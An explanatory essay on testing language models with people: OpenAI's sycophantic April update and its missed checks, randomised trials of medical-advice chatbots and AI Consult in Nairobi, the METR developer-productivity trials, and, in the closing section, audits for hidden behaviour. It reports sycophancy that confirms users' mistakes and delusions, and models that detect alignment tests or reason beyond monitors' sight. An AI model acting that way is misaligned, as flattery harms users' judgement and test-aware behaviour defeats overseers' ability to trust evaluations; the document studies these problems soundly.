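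The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback makes up a share w of the total, the frank answer leads by

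0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w.

The frank answer loses its lead when w passes one third. If w starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.1, either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead. Both together raise w to 0.4, and training then favours flattery. Engineers who tested the two changes separately would have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since neither account describes an experiment in which engineers removed one change at a time, as Rahimi had recommended in 2018.

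### What each check reported

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, programming, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Expert testers | Long conversations with the model, known as "vibe checks" | Some said that it "felt" slightly off |
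| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, preferences between two answers, usage | Favourable |
| Sycophancy evaluation | | None in the release process |

OpenAI wrote that its expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel specifically to discuss sycophancy in this version. If the employees are right, OpenAI's managers overruled staff who had correctly identified the problem, not just staff who vaguely felt something was wrong.

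The good offline evaluation results are not surprising. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and measured its general knowledge and how often it ended with a correct answer after a user repeatedly argued for a wrong one.

| Instructions to the model | General knowledge | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% |
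| None | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Be supportive and criticise gently | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Put agreement first | 53.6% | 8.7% |

Someone who looked only at the first column of scores would think the four versions almost equally good.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The restored version dated from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was sycophantic too, but OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and programming. An A/B test measures only the difference between two versions, so it could not have revealed a fault that both shared equally.

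### Why more users would not have helped

Flattery can raise every metric that OpenAI measured in its A/B test. Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied with the old version, and that the new one gives worse advice, which lowers satisfaction by 1 percentage point, but flatters more, which raises it by 3. Overall, satisfaction rises by 2 points. With 1,000 users in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.4 points either side of the measured difference, and with 100,000 it extends about 0.34. The larger test would make OpenAI much surer, correctly, that users liked the update. But better advice with no extra flattery could also produce a 2-point gain, and the test could not distinguish the two cases however many users it included.

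OpenAI had also used thumbs-up clicks as part of both the training reward and the outcome measured in the A/B test, so a version that had learned to get clicks by flattering users would tend to pass the test.

More users would reveal more cases of rare, serious harm only if somebody looked for them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters had no comparison group, and the cases cannot be attributed to an update that lasted a few days. They still illustrate the problem with the measure, because a person whose delusion the chatbot confirms may well click thumbs-up and return the next day. OpenAI was not then searching conversations for signs of distress.

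In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, but a longer test might not have caught the problem. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Throughout, people with the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful and more understanding than the other groups found theirs, and their sense that it understood them grew. A three-week A/B test that measured the same outcomes might therefore have favoured flattery as well.

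Even so, users complained loudly within two days of the release. People who complain in public are not a random sample of users, and a version can win an A/B test even though many users dislike it. A user who receives a compliment also can't tell that everyone else is getting the same one until people compare conversations.

### What sycophantic answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of sycophancy on users' judgement, which OpenAI had not measured, in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where most outsiders thought they were in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants chatted for eight turns about a real conflict of their own. The table gives the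 difference a sycophantic reply made on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person, in which half of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again for similar questions. A company that tested the two chatbots on how highly users rated them and whether users intended to return would have chosen the one that left people less willing to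 apologise.

The comparison exaggerates the contrast involved in a release decision, because the other chatbot disapproved of what participants had done, and its criticism may explain some of the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot for comparison and found smaller effects. After three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with others, and the researchers found no effect on intellectual humility. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one sycophantic conversation about it than after a neutral one. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, which concerned whether participants thought themselves right.

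When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbot styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say their chosen chatbot had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

Naveed and Fain's experiment suggests that more flattery does not always bring more approval. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of their four versions. The version told to put accuracy first got an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, while the one without special instructions got 4.41. The accurate version may have scored lower simply because it seemed colder. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the one without instructions, though with only about 50 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Even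 so, the ratings did not distinguish a version that was right 59.6% of the time under pressure from one that was right 8.7% of the time. The result also leaves some doubt about how much flattery contributed to the April update's success with users.

### Did testing fail, or did OpenAI test the wrong thing?

OpenAI ran several kinds of test and still released a faulty model, which is a fair point against relying on tests. But none of those tests was designed to find this fault, and that is a strong defence here because sycophancy was already a known problem. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, its researchers were already working on ways to measure related behaviour, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

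Sycophancy is also not hard to detect when researchers ask people about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), about 290 people rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy. The average ratings differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large gap. As a rule of thumb, a test needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, so a handful of people would be enough to detect a gap that large. Two successive versions of ChatGPT would differ much less, but even a gap of 0.2 standard deviations would need only about 400 people per group.

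This defence works only against faults that somebody has already identified. Expert testers are useful partly because they can notice something that nobody had thought to measure. Willison (2025) argues in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over these testers.

How much weight the testers' unease deserved depends on how often they had been right before, which OpenAI's accounts do not include. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers object to 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Among 100 updates, they would object to 6 bad ones and 9 good ones, so an update they objected to would have a 40% chance of being bad. A favourable A/B test should lower that figure only if bad updates do worse in A/B tests than good ones. An update that is bad because it flatters people would probably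 do better. If the chance was 40%, delaying the release for a test with a few hundred people would have been an easy decision. OpenAI now says that it should have paid closer attention to its testers.

### What a theory would have had to predict

A general theory of how networks learn would not have been much help here. OpenAI needed to know whether a particular mixture of rewards would make a particular behaviour more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out a condition for this. In an idealised version of reward training,

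new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose that a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and that every agreeing answer earns 1 more than every correcting one. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, from 0.25 to 0.68, and the model then agrees 40% of the time. If correcting answers earn 1 more instead, agreement falls to about 8%. When rewards vary within each group and β is small, the direction depends on which group has the higher average reward. Under stronger training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can reverse it.

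To check how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question containing a user's mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

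OpenAI could have made a similar measurement before training. When the reward is a weighted sum of signals, the gap in reward between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them is a weighted sum too. Engineers could therefore have estimated the gap for each signal and added the gaps using the planned weights. They would still have had to test the finished model, because the theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. The theory applies to any behaviour that someone can score, but it can't identify which behaviours to worry about.

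Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote a question rates the answers, since that person may believe a mistake the question contains. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks are a particularly risky signal, because they come from the users who asked the questions.

### What OpenAI promised and what it now measures

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to improve its A/B tests, give more weight to expert testers, try some updates on volunteers first and announce even subtle changes. In its earlier account, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities.

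The system card for GPT-5, the safety report OpenAI published with the model in August 2025, lists reduced sycophancy among the model's main improvements. In OpenAI's early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. These preliminary figures come from the same kind of experiment as in April, but this time it measured an outcome that could reveal sycophancy. The figures are relative reductions, so they do not show how common sycophantic answers remained.

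Later reports cover some related harms. In October 2025, OpenAI said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported evaluations of emotional reliance, along with early A/B measurements of how often bad answers occurred in sensitive situations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of emotional reliance among users under 18. These tests use deliberately difficult cases, and OpenAI warns that the scores do not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

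OpenAI still has a commercial reason to measure users' approval. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

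## Randomised trials with people: medical advice and programming

OpenAI assigned users at random in its A/B test but mainly measured whether they liked the new model. Researchers can also use random assignment to test whether a language model helps people make better decisions, recover sooner or finish their work faster. Several teams ran such trials for medical advice and programming between 2024 and 2026. Their results often differed from the models' test scores, and sometimes from what the users believed.

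### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed conditions that might explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key.

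Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK read these scenarios and imagined being the patient. The researchers assigned them at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use any method they normally would, and most relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each participant did one or two scenarios, and the trial continued until each of the four groups had given 600 responses. In each response, the participant chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered. The list counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the answer key.

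The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models, without a human in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
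| Participant chooses the best action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group was better than people with a chatbot at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). This implies that the control group's rate was at most about 48%. The control group was also more likely to name the most serious possibilities. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right course of action. Across all four groups, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

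Working alone, the models identified a relevant cause 94.9% of the time on average, while participants using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. But what a person does about a headache matters more than whether they can name its cause, and the models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time on average. Some of the bad decisions would therefore have happened even if every participant had described the scenario perfectly and followed the advice.

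The statistical tests treat the 600 responses in each group as independent, although most people gave two and all the responses concern the same ten scenarios. Allowing for this would widen the intervals, but probably not enough to remove the control group's lead. The small number of scenarios is a bigger limitation. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions and note that results might differ for rare ones.

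### Where the information went missing

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models did in the conversations.

To see why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the information the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and nine never did. The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar messages describing a brain haemorrhage, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. In another conversation, the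 model gave both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Participants then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

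*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) partly blames training, which teaches a model to continue the text it receives but not to notice what is missing from it. A doctor who hears about a headache will ask how suddenly it began, because the answer can distinguish a minor problem from an emergency. The models in the trial did ask some questions, so they differ from doctors in degree.

People with medical training can do much better with a model's help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the control group. Medical students know which details matter and can recognise a sensible suggestion. But their cases were also harder to solve without help than those in Bean's trial. In one case, about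 a rare blood vessel disease, 85% of the students with a model found the answer and nobody in the control group did. Bean's control group could search the internet for common complaints, so there was less room for a chatbot to help.

### What exam questions and simulated patients missed

Developers usually support claims about medical ability with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the three models on 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for doctors. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the exam score was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition.

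The models' exam scores overestimated how well participants would do, and had almost no correlation with participants' results, so they were little help in predicting which topics would give people the most trouble. In several cases a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions on a topic correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people who consulted it about that topic gave a correct answer.

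The researchers also replaced the participants with another language model, which played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. They were also much more uniform, choosing the right action in either all ten attempts or none for 26 of the 30 combinations.

The team fitted a straight line to the two sets of scores to see whether the simulation at least identified the difficult scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the course of action, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. They are imprecise because each line was fitted to only ten scenarios, but the slope for GPT-4o on naming conditions was −0.01 ± 0.34, which is far from 1. Someone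 could program a simulated patient to forget symptoms and ignore advice, but they would need data from real people to know how often it should do so.

The format of a test also matters for newer models. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test forced the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and stopped it from asking questions. They gave 17 scenarios to five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in the exam format and as messages a patient might write, and the results differed between the two formats. No patients or members of the public took part, so the experiment can't show whether people now do better with these models than Bean's participants did in 2024.

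### A warning light for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a supervised internship see most patients. When an officer types notes during a visit, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends them to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer has to acknowledge, but the officer still makes every decision. This arrangement avoids some of the problems in Bean's trial, because a trained person describes the case and judges the advice.

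*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. The table gives the results from March onwards, after the clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool. The last column is calculated from the other two. For example, avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits is a fall of 5.5 percentage points. If that is 16% of the original rate, the original rate was about 35%.

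| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided | Approximate error rate without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% (22 to 41) | 11.3 | 28% and 19% |
| Ordering tests | 10% (1 to 19) | 27.8 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 18.1 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 13.9 | 57% and 49% |

These are substantial improvements for a tool whose model was no longer the newest when the results appeared. But the doctors on the panel saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490 for those without it. A longer note may reflect a more careful examination or just more typing. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where the amount of written detail probably matters most.

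The doctors also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error, with scores of 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. They did not know who had used the tool, so their disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22% instead of 13%. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians who had been responding to a language model's warnings may have learned to write notes that language models rate highly. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees were among the researchers.

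The effect also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, with a confidence interval that included zero, and clinicians left many red warnings unresolved. Penda then coached them, shared success stories and showed each clinician how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from more than a third to about a fifth. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use it. A clinic that used the same software without the coaching might see little benefit.

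All 36 clinicians who answered a survey about AI Consult said that it improved the care they gave. Patients reported less of a difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, which could easily be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this follow-up. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they had got the medicine they wanted.

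### Did the patients recover?

Another team, including some of the same people, then ran a trial designed to measure patients' recovery. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

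After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. It looks odd that the AI group had slightly more failures but lower adjusted odds. This can happen when the groups are spread unevenly over the clinics, as they were here. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, and another had 90 and 585. An invented example shows the effect:

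| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 32 failures in 1,000 (3.2%) | 16 in 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 in 250 (0.8%) | 10 in 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 34 in 1,250 (2.7%) | 26 in 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic, yet the combined figures make it look harmful.

The best estimate after adjustment is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 failures per 1,000, and this trial had fewer than half that many. The number needed is actually higher, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial of hospital admissions and deaths, which are even rarer, would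 need more than 100,000 patients.

The tool clearly improved the notes again. Expert reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. But the tool made no detectable difference to whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics, or to how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Most of Penda's patients recover whatever the clinician does, so no tool could improve outcomes much. The evidence so far is that AI Consult improves the records and may slightly improve patients' health, which is less than the first study alone would have led someone to expect.

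Reviewers also examined 1,000 red warnings. They judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. A benchmark that graded the advice would not have shown how often officers followed it, which matters because a warning makes no difference to a patient if nobody acts on it.

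### Sixteen programmers and 246 tasks

It is easier to time a programmer than to detect whether a patient recovers faster. Most early experiments found that AI tools made programming faster, by 56% in one case. However, that experiment used a small exercise with ready-made tests, and others counted lines of code or finished changes. An AI tool can increase both counts without making anyone more productive, by writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller changes.

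METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoided these problems in a trial between February and June 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe how 16 developers listed real tasks from large public projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI for that task. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

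Over 246 tasks, the average time was 34% longer when AI was allowed. By chance, those tasks had been slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates, so the researchers corrected for this. In simplified form, they fitted

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(estimated time),

where AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use it and 0 if not. The logarithm turns a percentage change into a fixed difference. The fitted value of b was about 0.17, which means that allowing AI increased the time by 19%. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the direction is moderately well supported and the size is uncertain.

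Developers who were allowed to use AI could also choose not to, so anyone who knew exactly when AI saves time would never have lost time by having permission. Some of the slowdown must therefore come from developers using AI when it did not help, either because they overrated it or because they preferred the easier way of working. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: overoptimism, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unwritten conventions that the AI did not know, and unreliable suggestions. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The evidence for these causes is much weaker than the main result because it relies on interviews and on comparisons between small groups of tasks.

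We cannot conclude that AI slowed down programmers in general in 2025, because most programmers do not have five years' experience with the code they work on. The researchers expected that people working on small or unfamiliar projects might well have been faster with AI.

### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had shortened them by 20%, when it had actually lengthened them by 19%. The 34 economists and 54 machine learning researchers who made forecasts also expected AI to save time, by an average of 39% and 38% respectively.

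The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their time estimates for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the measured times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they could not tell how AI affected the time a task took, because that meant comparing the task they had finished with a version of it that never took place. The measured times also came from the developers, who logged them after each task, but they could check a clock, and the researchers had screen recordings.

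A company that judged productivity by lines of code would have made the same mistake as the programmers, because they wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected task time when AI was allowed.

A later survey suggests another reason why people overestimate the benefit. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but only between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise not have bothered with. For example, someone might spend four hours of an eight-hour day on normal work and the other four directing AI through chores that would take 20 hours by hand. They would do 24 hours' worth of work in 8, which is three times as fast. But if an hour of those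 chores is worth only a fifth as much as an hour of normal work, the chores are worth four hours of normal work, and the day is no more valuable than it would have been without AI.

METR doubts that even the value figures are accurate. Only about 2% of the people it emailed answered. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The median respondent also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when participants in the first trial were taking longer with AI than without it.

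### Why a larger trial was less conclusive

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results and warned readers not to rely on them.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
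| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, but there is stronger evidence of a change between the trials. If we treat the first two rows as independent, they differ by about 2.3 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But six of the original developers are missing from the second row, and they may have differed from the ten who returned.

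The main problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

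Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit, but the trial doesn't cover the tasks they withhold. If ten tasks each take two hours by hand, and AI shortens six of them by 5% and the other four by 60%, the total falls from 20 hours to 14.6, a saving of 27%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial will show a saving of only 13%. Adding more developers who withhold tasks in the same way would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

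Other problems arose after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks for which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the longest of those tasks, the average time for the rest is shorter, and AI appears less useful than it is. Many developers had also begun to use agents, AI tools that work alone for a while, and did something else in the meantime, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

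METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, and that its own estimates are more likely too low than too high. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, put the time saved at 6% for the whole sample and between 5% and 25% for different tasks and developers. It also produced an estimate of 20% using values chosen to favour a large effect. No reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers didn't submit, and AI may have helped most with those.

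METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, or giving all developers a fixed set of tasks. A fixed set would stop developers from withholding tasks that suit AI, but it would bring back the artificial exercises that the first trial avoided. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would make developers less selective about the tasks they submit, but even fewer keen AI users would agree to take part.

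### How long a result lasts

| Trial | When people took part | When the results appeared | Main models or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scenarios | August to October 2024 | February 2026 | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ |
| AI Consult, errors in notes | January to April 2025 | July 2025 | GPT-4o |
| AI Consult, recovery | April to July 2025 | June 2026 | GPT-4o |
| Developers, first trial | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
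| Developers, second trial | From August 2025 | February 2026 | Newer tools, including Claude Code and Codex |

Bean's participants talked to models that were well out of date when the results appeared sixteen months later. In July 2026, *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* still called them "frontier LLMs". Agweyu and colleagues more carefully describe their own results as a "temporal benchmark", not a fixed estimate of what the technology can do. The developers' 19% slowdown went out of date fastest, as METR itself believed within a year that the effect had reversed.

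Some of these findings should hold for newer models even if the numbers change. The models in Bean's trial did well on exam questions, but the people who used them did badly, so a newer model's higher exam score is not by itself a reason to expect the public to do better with it. A model that asked more questions and gave one clear recommendation might well help, but finding out would take another trial with people. Developers may also keep misjudging how AI affects their speed, because a better AI does not make it easier to estimate how long a task would have taken without it.

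Repeating a trial need not be slow or expensive. Bean's participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, and the conversations took less than two months. Most of the delay came from analysis and publication. A company could run the same test on every major model before release, and Bean and colleagues recommend testing of this kind. METR paid more in its first trial, roughly $74,000 for about 490 hours of work. Trials that forbid AI will also become more expensive as working without it becomes slower by comparison and fewer people agree to do it.

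A trial of patients' recovery is harder to speed up because it needs many thousands of patients and weeks of follow-up, and the clinic may want to change models before it ends. Penda's software has a partial remedy, a "shadow mode" in which the model reviews a visit without showing its warnings to the clinician. Penda used this to see which warnings the control group would have received. A clinic could also use it to compare a new model's warnings with those of the trial's model on the same visits. If they were nearly the same, the old result would probably still apply. If they were different, the clinic would not know whether its clinicians would act on the new warnings, even if reviewers thought them better.

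## Audits for hidden behaviour: questioning a model and looking inside it

A language model may behave differently in a test because it can sometimes detect that it is being tested, whereas a lithium tablet has the same chemistry inside a trial as outside it. OpenAI says that such detection has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests.

The problem is most serious for *alignment evaluations*, which test whether a model acts as its developer intends when it has a chance to cheat, deceive someone or break a rule. A model would pass these evaluations if it behaved well only when it suspected it was being tested. Researchers have therefore begun to *audit* models, which means searching for unwanted behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. Some auditors only question the model (black-box methods), while others also examine or alter its internal numerical values (white-box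 methods).

### How often models suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic also found such suspicions more often in this model's output than in that of the company's other recent models. The company says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

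The 96% comes from a single test. A model can consider that something might be a test without concluding that it is, and the figure doesn't show that suspicion changed the model's behaviour. If the model were equally suspicious in ordinary use, its behaviour in the test could still be typical.

A clean result shows less when the model often suspects that it is being tested. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 test runs without a failure. By the rule of three, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate in runs of this kind is below 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 show what it does when it suspects nothing, and the limit for such runs is 3/40, or 7.5%.

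Counting what a model writes may also miss suspicions that it does not write down. Models can now do a lot of reasoning without putting it into words. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take about 6 minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

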